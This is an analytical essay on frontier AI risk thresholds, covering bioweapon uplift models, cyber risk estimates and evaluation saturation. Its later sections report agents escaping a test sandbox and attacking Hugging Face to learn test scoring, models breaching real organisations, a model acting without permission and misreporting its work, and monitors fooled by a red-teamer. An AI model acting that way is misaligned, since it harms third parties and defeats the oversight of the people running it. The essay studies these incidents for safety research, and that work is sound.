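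He then imagined a future AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables ten more science graduates in every hundred to produce a virus about as complex as influenza within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel appointed by the US national security community rates as satisfactory. Without safeguards, such a system would raise the annual chance of an epidemic to about 1.0 percent and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, a value based on US government guidance, the extra 12,000 deaths amount to about $100 billion. If AI or other technology also helped attackers find new viruses, the expected toll would be about 52,000.

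The trial result accounts for only part of the increase. Righetti also assumed that the same AI would double the PhDs' success rate in the laboratory and raise the "others" group's tenfold. He assumed that graduates and others would attempt attacks twice as often, because people are more willing to try something they expect to work. The table below adds these changes one at a time, using his central estimates.

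| Assumptions | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| Inputs as in the table above | 0.16% |
| Ten more graduates in 100 manage the laboratory work | 0.47% |
| PhDs' success also doubles, and that of others rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| Graduates and others also make twice as many attempts | 1.14% |

The trial result on its own accounts for about a third of the rise. The doubling of attempts, which no capability evaluation can measure, adds more than any other step. The table does not show the AI's help with attack planning because Righetti left the chance of overcoming practical obstacles unchanged. He thought the benefit of easier planning would be roughly cancelled out by the lower average ability of the people the AI newly enabled.

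He also added the trial's ten points to the graduates' success rate, which may overstate the gain. The trial's participants would earn money by succeeding within three months, but Righetti estimates that only about 32 percent of attackers who put in a month's work would last three. If only those attackers gained the ten points, the average gain would be about 3 points, and the second row would be 0.26 percent instead of 0.47. That figure may be too low, since some attackers would persist for a year and gain more, and early progress with an AI might keep others from giving up.

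Hong and colleagues' trial provides no evidence that mid-2025 models met the laboratory condition. The upper end of its 95 percent interval for the uplift was only about 7 points, although its tasks were not quite the ones Righetti has in mind.

### What the figure of 12,000 deaths means

Dividing 12,000 deaths by the rise of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Righetti's tables list 2.5 million, which would make the increase about 21,000 deaths a year. The most likely explanation is that the tables mix means and medians. He estimated with 90 percent confidence that an epidemic would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. If the death toll follows a log-normal distribution (a skewed distribution in which a few very large values raise the mean), its median is 1 million and its mean is about 2.7 million.

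The headline estimate uses the medians of the simulated results, 2,000 and 14,000 deaths, but expected harm is a mean. Under the same log-normal assumption, each mean is about four times the median, so the AI system would add roughly 50,000 expected deaths a year. Most of those deaths come from unlikely cases in which several inputs are near the top of their ranges at once.

Righetti's 90 percent intervals for the annual chance of an epidemic are very wide, running from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the AI system and from 0.15 to 13 percent with it. The two calculations share most of their inputs, so the overlap between the intervals doesn't imply that the AI might make no difference. If attacks are ten times rarer than he thinks, both estimates fall tenfold and the AI still multiplies the risk by about seven. The ratio is therefore less uncertain than either estimate, although it still depends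 on how much AI raises the success and attempt rates.

### What experts and forecasters made of it

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to read a draft and give their own estimates, and advised them to spend about five hours on it. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 percent without the AI system to 0.6 percent with it, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Some reviewers gave 90 percent ranges that did not overlap.

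The experts' median estimates also rose by very different proportions. The estimated chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, but estimated expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Taking the median of each answer separately can produce this mismatch, and it is a reason not to read much into the exact figures.

The reviewers also disagreed about substance. One thought AI might have a stronger effect than others expected, while another could not see it solving the technical problems for a lone attacker. Three declined to raise the attempt rate, and one of them called doing so too speculative. Leaving out that increase reduces the final figure in the table above from 1.14 to 0.69 percent.

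Because the reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers first, their broad agreement with him only weakly confirms his estimates. A larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute is better evidence in this respect, because its 46 experts and 22 superforecasters had not seen them. Righetti reports that on the nearest comparable question, their median estimate rose from 0.3 percent a year to about 2 percent. He suspects that the survey's starting figure is higher because it includes laboratory accidents. His estimate and the survey are not fully independent, since he used the survey's answers to help set some of his inputs. Both groups expected AI of this kind to multiply the risk by about six or seven.

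### Bayesian networks and cyber risk

Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the factors depend on one another. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have an 80 percent chance at each of two steps, while the other half have a 10 percent chance at each. The average chance is 45 percent per step, and multiplying the averages gives 20 percent. The true success rate is 32.5 percent, because most of the people who get through the first step are skilled and will probably get through the second. Righetti adjusted for this by judgement, raising his estimate for practical obstacles because anyone who had managed the laboratory work was probably unusually capable.

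A Bayesian network represents such dependence explicitly. Jackson and colleagues propose using one to set thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks, because companies' current thresholds are binary and rarely include probabilities. The network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as an attacker's skill or the quality of a phishing message (one that tricks people into giving up passwords or money). Arrows run from each node to the nodes it influences. The modeller then assigns a probability to each possible state of a node, given the states of the nodes that point to it.

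A network with two nodes and invented numbers illustrates the calculation. A phishing message has a 30 percent chance of being expert quality, and recipients fall for 10 percent of expert messages but 4 percent of others. The overall success rate is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4, or 5.8 percent. If an evaluation then shows that attackers with a new AI model can bring 80 percent of messages up to expert quality, the estimated success rate rises to 8.8 percent.

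The calculation also works in reverse. In the original case, if a recipient falls for a message, the chance that it was an expert message rises from 30 to 52 percent. Analysts can therefore use reports of real attacks to update their estimate of what attackers can do. In a larger network, an algorithm passes each change to every connected node.

Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, so modellers have to get much of their input from experts. A modeller can treat an expert's opinion as a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert estimates a success rate of 10 percent, the modeller counts this as 20 observations, and a field study then finds 20 successes in 100 messages. The combined estimate is (2 + 20) / (20 + 100), or about 18 percent. If the opinion counted as 400 observations, the combined estimate would be 12 percent.

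Jackson and colleagues suggest basing this weight on the expert's confidence. That seems risky, because a confident expert may be no more accurate than a hesitant one. Past accuracy on similar questions, where recorded, would be a better guide.

Bayesian networks have a long history in ecological risk assessment, but researchers have hardly used them for AI. Jackson and colleagues expect the first networks for AI to be small and to cover only a few of the most important thresholds. A network makes a set of opinions consistent and shows which of them most affect the result, but the result is still based on opinion rather than evidence.

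### Who can get the model

Uplift trials and capability thresholds don't account for how a developer releases its model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its estimate of expected harm. For each route of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would have occurred without AI. It adds up the results and multiplies the total by an "exposure scalar". The scalar is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers and lower for one that only vetted customers can use. It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

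Suppose a model would add $1 billion of harm a year through public access. With the same capabilities, it would add $100 million if access were limited to vetted customers (a scalar of 0.1) and $3 billion if its weights were published (a scalar of 3).

Anterola and colleagues want a common unit so that outsiders can compare companies' thresholds. In cybersecurity, Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's High level describes what the model can do. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Converting both thresholds into expected harm would show how much they differ.

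The conversion from uplift to expected harm is very sensitive to the baseline figure for losses. One estimate of the world's annual cost of cybercrime is $500 billion, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If an AI model made successful attacks 1 percent more common, it would add $5 billion a year in losses by the first figure and $166 million by the second. Anterola and colleagues consider reported losses a serious underestimate and use the $500 billion, but only as a rough guide.

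They describe the rest of their cyber inputs as illustrative, and their evidence is weakest on how much each type of release changes the harm. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any numerical minimum threshold. For automated AI research, which could worsen many dangers at once, they don't estimate harm and instead base their threshold on the speed of AI progress.

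### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

These estimates don't establish how much risk is too much. Righetti argues that the effect of his imagined AI system meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition sets no minimum probability, so any epidemic in his scenario would meet it, whether the chance was 1 percent a year or one in a billion.

A risk threshold provides the missing limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI, cites examples from other industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's risk of killing any given member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

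Koessler and her co-authors recommend that AI developers first decide how much risk they will accept, then build a risk model to find the capability at which a system would exceed that limit. Developers would set the threshold at that capability and pair it with the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. They would still base most of their decisions on capability thresholds, because they can test capabilities far more reliably than they can estimate risk.

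Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a lone-attacker epidemic. With Righetti's central estimates, each percentage point of uplift among science graduates adds about 0.03 percentage points to that chance (20 million × 1% × 26% × 0.03 per million × 20%). If nothing else changed, the capability threshold would be an uplift of about 3 percentage points, which is much more definite than "meaningful assistance".

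The threshold is also very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for the graduates' attempt rate runs from a tenth of his central estimate to ten times it. The threshold would be an uplift of 32 points at the lowest rate in that range and 0.3 points at the highest. A trial could realistically test for a 32-point rise, but it would need about 15,000 people in each group to rule out a 0.3-point rise.

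*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives several reasons to set a limit anyway. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a result, that the risk was acceptable all along. It lets a company or government spend safety money consistently across different dangers. It may also avoid committing developers to safeguards that turn out to be unsuitable, since they can choose how to meet the limit.

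According to the paper, using risk thresholds also has drawbacks. AI risk is difficult to estimate, there is an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and value judgements are needed about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. The paper describes regulators as the most legitimate people to make these judgements. For now, it recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them.

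### Guesses with and without numbers

Critics can fairly call most of these numbers guesses, and a figure such as 1.05 percent is more precise than the evidence supports. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought even a trained biologist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. He also notes that two earlier researchers, Bunn and Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism with similar models.

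The usual reply, which is largely right, is that a threshold without numbers rests on the same guesses and hides them. A company that restricts a model because it gives novices "meaningful" help has assumed that enough of them would misuse it to justify the restriction. Releasing a model just below that level assumes that slightly less help would not lead to enough misuse to justify one. Both decisions depend on an estimate of the attempt rate. Because Righetti stated his assumption that attempts would double, three reviewers could reject it and anyone can calculate how that changes the result, which they could not do with a threshold defined only as "meaningful" help.

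The reply shows that words are no better than numbers, but it doesn't show that the numbers are good enough to settle a decision. A developer that wanted to release a model could choose an attempt rate near the bottom of Righetti's range, which would reduce the estimated risk almost tenfold and still be defensible. Anterola and colleagues had good reason to withhold a figure for biology, because they wanted a minimum standard that an outside body could enforce. A rough estimate is enough for Righetti's purpose, which was to show what a test result might imply and which assumptions most affect the answer.

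So the numbers are most useful for comparisons. They can show that uplift to graduates matters more than the same uplift to the far smaller number of PhDs, or that a defence would save more lives after a new model appears. They are much less reliable for deciding whether the risk from one model is just above or below a fixed limit.

### The data that are missing

The attempt rate is the weakest input to estimates of expected harm from biological attacks. From case studies, Righetti inferred roughly two attempts in 30 years by science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic pathogen if they could have made one. Many foiled or abandoned plots never become public. For ricin, a poison that cannot cause an epidemic, public records suggest about one incident in the United States every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year had such intentions, over thirty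 times the recorded rate of incidents. Police and intelligence agencies may hold better records, but even those could not show how people would behave once AI had made an attack easier.

Researchers also know little about the obstacles outside the laboratory. Righetti had to estimate them from loosely related cases. In one database, 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents had succeeded. He also considered bank robberies and other high-value heists, plots to kill US presidents, and the error rates of people doing unfamiliar tasks. Supervised exercises in which testers try to get past existing controls would give more direct evidence, and some have already taken place privately.

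The effect of defences is just as hard to estimate. Righetti's main estimates assume that the developer has no safeguards. If safeguards denied the AI's help to 90 percent of would-be attackers, the added chance of an epidemic would fall from about 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points a year, but if they stopped only half, it would still be about 0.45. A company's filters may stop nearly all casual misuse but a much smaller share of determined attempts, so a success rate measured on ordinary users could overstate the protection against serious attackers.

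Finally, nobody knows how well calibrated the experts are, meaning whether events to which they give a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. Waiting for epidemics will not settle this, because even twenty years without an attack of this kind would barely help to distinguish a low risk from one ten times higher. If the true chance is 0.15 percent a year, the probability of twenty years without an attack is 97 percent. If it is 1.5 percent a year, the probability is still 74 percent.

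Researchers can test forecasters' calibration on questions that can be answered sooner. In Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, experts and superforecasters overestimated both how many novices would complete the core tasks and how much AI would help them. But this is only one trial, and even good forecasts about laboratory work would be weak evidence that a person can predict how many people want to start an epidemic.

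## Risks that arise without a crossed threshold

The risk models above begin with a person who decides to attack. But an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can also do harm that nobody asked for. Such harm is a reason to doubt premise 5, that no model below a threshold leads to comparable harm in some other way.

The harm an agent does depends on its capability, its propensity (what it tends to do) and its opportunity (the access and permissions it has). Suppose models A and B each succeed in half of their attempts to break into poorly protected computers, but B tries far more often and has network access in far more of its tasks.

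| Model | Success rate when it tries | Share of tasks in which it tries | Tasks with network access per month | Break-ins per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| B | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 500 |
| B with A's access | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| C, a weaker model | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 50 |

A and B would get the same score on a capability evaluation, although B causes 10,000 times as many break-ins. Reducing B's access to A's level prevents 99 percent of B's break-ins without changing the model. C is only a tenth as likely as A to succeed but causes 1,000 times as many break-ins, so a capability threshold between A and C would put the safeguards on A instead of C.

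### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not intend to release, could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran them as agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents found a way out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

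METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents did so despite recognising that it was outside their task. They were trying to cheat on the test, often because they could not pass it honestly. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked.

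OpenAI had not publicly rated any model Critical in cybersecurity by then, but the prototype may have been at or near that level, since the agents found previously unknown flaws and got into a well-defended system with nobody directing them. Fortune (2026) describes Astra as the first Critical model that OpenAI plans to *release*, which leaves open whether the prototype was also Critical. The attack is therefore not a clear case of harm from a model below the threshold. But the threshold could hardly have prevented the attack, because it happened during the kind of test that shows whether a model has crossed the threshold.

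Checking the models' behavior during training had a better chance of catching the problem. When OpenAI later reviewed its records, it found that cheating and probing of systems outside the task had both become more common over the training runs behind the prototype. Training had sometimes rewarded both. The trend would have been harder to spot at the time, because the reviewers already knew what to look for.

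Other warnings were easier to recognize at the time. In May, agents accessed the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them. The company believes the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

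Testing the agents one at a time would also have understated what they could do together. METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

### Breaches through an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had left a connection open.

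The models used basic techniques, so much weaker models might have managed the same. A threshold like OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns attacks on well-defended systems, does not help assess that risk. The check most likely to have prevented these breaches was a simple one on opportunity, confirming before the first run that the connection was closed. Anthropic adds that monitoring the logs as the tests ran would have exposed the mistake sooner.

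Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. This description fits some of the runs better than others. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, and its code ran on 15 real systems. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

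The open connection gave all three models the opportunity, but their propensities may have differed. Anthropic is rightly cautious about comparing them, because each model had a different task and there were only six runs in all.

### Two versions of Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases, at first only to businesses, two days after rating it Critical in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

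Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in tests the new model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The issue, it reports, was "not simply" that the model was more powerful. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and how it reported its work.

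OpenAI's 2025 framework has no High or Critical level for this sort of conduct. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra because of a capability threshold, but it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. The second decision is good evidence that a developer can act on propensity when a release is at stake, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a threshold decision. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's report did not name. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether a later model meets the same standard.

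Jain also said that the model had improved on "laziness", a tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The Hugging Face agents had similarly become more likely to go out of bounds the longer they worked. Making a model more useful can therefore worsen its behaviour without any jump in a dangerous ability.

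### Assessing a company instead of a model

The Hugging Face attack and the Claude breaches both happened during testing, and the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released to customers. A risk assessment shortly before public release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* pilots another approach, which assesses companies instead of a single model at release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable at intervals, whether or not a release is due.

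METR's main question was whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps operating although no human knows about it or has allowed it. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, the first two of which correspond roughly to capability and propensity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence on each:

- **Means.** Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They did much worse at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary.
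- **Motive.** Faced with hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.
- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, the nearest equivalent of a model's written reasoning.

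METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The Hugging Face attack fits this judgement fairly well. Hundreds of agents worked together without permission for days, and OpenAI was able to shut the models down after it noticed. The attack was not strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself.

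The companies could redact their own private information from the published report but had no right to approve it. Any of them could have withdrawn from the pilot without public notice. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. The pilot is therefore better evidence about the four companies as a group than about any one of them.

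### Small harms that add up

Some harms build up without a model doing anything that looks dangerous. Suppose poor financial advice from a chatbot costs each of 500 million users $400 a year. The total, $200 billion, is on the scale of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but no single answer would reveal a dangerous capability. The total also depends on the number of users, which can double while the model stays the same.

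Risks of this sort can easily drop out of a framework. Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, traces how OpenAI handled persuasion, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion on a scale from low to critical. In April 2025 the company removed it, saying it did not suit a framework for preventing specified severe harms. The company left it to usage policies and misuse investigations, which have no published thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI included "harmful manipulation" in the document it wrote to meet Californian and European rules.

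Maynard finds little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in the meantime, and attributes its return to the regulators. He argues that whether a risk stays in the frameworks companies write for themselves depends on four filters: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. The filters are his interpretation of the dates, which are easy to check.

There is a reasonable case for handling slow harms outside these frameworks, because people can often see them growing and correct them, which is not true of a pandemic. Halting development would also be poorly suited to a harm like bad financial advice. But someone still has to measure the total harm, which testing a model before release cannot do.

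### How far capability limits the damage

None of the incidents caused harm near the scale the frameworks are meant to prevent. Premise 5 concerns *comparable* harm, so the incidents weaken it but do not refute it.

A defender of capability thresholds can also point out that a model cannot do what it lacks the ability to do, however badly it tends to behave. METR's reassuring conclusion in the risk report relies on this point. METR found that the agents plausibly had the motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, but that the danger was small because they lacked the means.

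I find this convincing for a model that falls far short of every ability a catastrophe would require. It is less convincing for a model just below the published thresholds, because access can make up for a lack of skill. An agent that already has permission to change a power company's control software doesn't need to find a zero-day to cause a blackout. The thresholds would have to cover the abilities that matter for such an agent, including stealth, and account for its access.

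Some frameworks have begun to do this. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI depends partly on how heavily people rely on the model and how much access it has. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. The company's plan after the Hugging Face attack includes behavior tests for models it uses only internally, and limits that trigger intervention if a model misbehaves during training.

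The new monitoring seems to have helped. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions during training, and Mint reports that an alert reached the company after 15 minutes. In July, agents had been on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI noticed the activity that exposed the attack. Stopping the September run still took about another two and a half hours. Under the plan OpenAI published in August, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

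These additions answer much of the criticism well, but adopting them means accepting that a capability finding is not enough on its own to clear a model that acts autonomously inside a company.

### What propensity tests would have to show

Developers cannot simply add a propensity score to the capability score, because propensity varies widely with the set-up. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than 100 times lower with the instructions and software that customers get than with the simpler set-up that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

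Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of research runs and 0.1 percent of runs in the customer version. A developer that ran 300 tests, all on the customer version, would have about a 74 percent chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.999^300). A useful propensity test has to cover the conditions in which the model will work, including long runs, impossible tasks and contact with other agents.

It also has to separate attempts from successes. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Yet according to Mint, UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The two findings may reflect different tests, but both could be true on the same test. For example, an older model that attempts an attack in 10 percent of runs and succeeds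 in a fifth of those attempts completes an attack in 2 percent of runs. A newer model that attempts an attack in only 5 percent of runs but succeeds in four-fifths of those attempts completes one in 4 percent of runs.

Researchers would then need to show that how a model behaves in tests predicts how it behaves in real work. METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks in its risk report, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Researchers could check this by scoring successive versions of a model during training and seeing whether those with worse scores later cause more incidents in internal use.

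It also matters whether small violations predict large ones. An agent that looks up an answer online might or might not attack a company to get it. The Decoder reports that METR wants incident investigations to examine whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, trace the behaviour to particular training runs where possible, and establish whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. A remedy that only teaches a model to avoid one kind of cheating might leave the general tendency to cheat in place.

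Even a valid test can easily miss rare behaviour. Ruling out an attempt rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 independent runs with no attempts. Even after that result, a company whose agents perform 10 million tasks a month could see up to 1,000 attempts a month. Logs of real internal work contain far more runs than any test suite, so they are probably the better place to look for rare misconduct, as long as monitors can detect it.

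## How quickly findings go out of date

A capability finding describes one model, in one set-up, on the date of the test. Premise 6 is that the finding still holds when somebody relies on it, which may be months later. For example, the laboratory trial with 153 novices used models from mid-2025, but novices could use newer ones by the time its results appeared in 2026.

A finding can go out of date because a new model replaces the tested one, the tested model improves, or models become too capable for the test to measure.

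Developers replace models quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November (Zvi, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Independent testers have trouble keeping up. According to METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases for lack of capacity. After its May 2026 update, the tracker had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's September release, it had 10 business days of access and used five tasks.

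Official reviews are slower still. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. Later that year, its editors decided they could not wait for the second edition to update it, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that the best models completed half the time grew from about 40 minutes of human work to over two hours. The gains in reasoning also came largely without bigger training runs, so a rule requiring new tests only after a bigger run would have missed much of the change.

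### When the tested model improves

A model can improve without changing its name. UK AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take human experts about 20 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 37 percent of the time. But the later version also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the earlier version had never completed.

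Better software around a model, or more computing time, can have a similar effect. The security firm XBOW compared Mythos Preview with the cheaper GPT-5.5 and found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, claims that much of what changed for programmers between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, the tools the models run in, rather than from the models themselves. The post relies on programmers' impressions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also says that METR does not test models in these tools, although METR's tracker lists both among the set-ups METR chooses from.

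### AISI's cyber estimates

AISI measures cyber ability by a model's time horizon on hacking tasks, at a success rate of 80 percent. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, for models since late 2024 that could use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second.

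Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as saying it was unclear whether this was "an isolated break" or the start of a faster trend.

AISI could not easily find out, because both models succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time on the longest tasks in the suite. Raising the token limit would have pushed success rates so high that AISI could no longer have calculated a horizon reliably. Testers need the extra computation to get a fair picture of a model's ability, but it can also make the test too easy to measure that ability.

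### Why METR could say only "at least 16 hours"

Saturation is easy to recognise in an ordinary question set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Frontier models have since scored between 88 and 93 percent, and they can hardly go higher because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

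METR's time-horizon suite saturates when it has too few tasks that a model usually fails. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR needs tasks on both sides of that length to locate it.

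Long tasks were scarce by early 2026. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person 8 hours or more, and Lee puts the hardest at about 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, of which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. METR's 95 percent interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

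Mythos Preview was even stronger. When METR added it to the tracker on 8 May, it could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Models with true horizons of 30 hours and 300 hours might get similar results on these tasks.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that METR's suite is saturated only at the 50 percent level, and that plenty of room remains if one demands success 80 or 95 percent of the time. He is right about METR's suite, where Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon was about 4 hours, but the same model saturated AISI's suite at 80 percent. The right level also depends on the danger. A 50 percent success rate may be enough for someone attacking computers, who can often try again.

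The human times are uncertain too. Witkin has criticised METR's sample of human testers as small and biased. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times, including for tasks that no human finished. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This is fairly good news for premise 6, since the speed at which findings age depends on the doubling time. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

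### Longer tasks and human graders

METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. They added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article.

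The exponential growth continued on tasks that a computer can check, but results differed on tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 still reached a level that METR called "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

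The two ways to replace a saturated test, with longer tasks or with open-ended ones, are both slow, and models keep improving while the testers work. Longer tasks require data on how long people take to do them. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give up a month for it. Open-ended tasks need expert graders, who may disagree.

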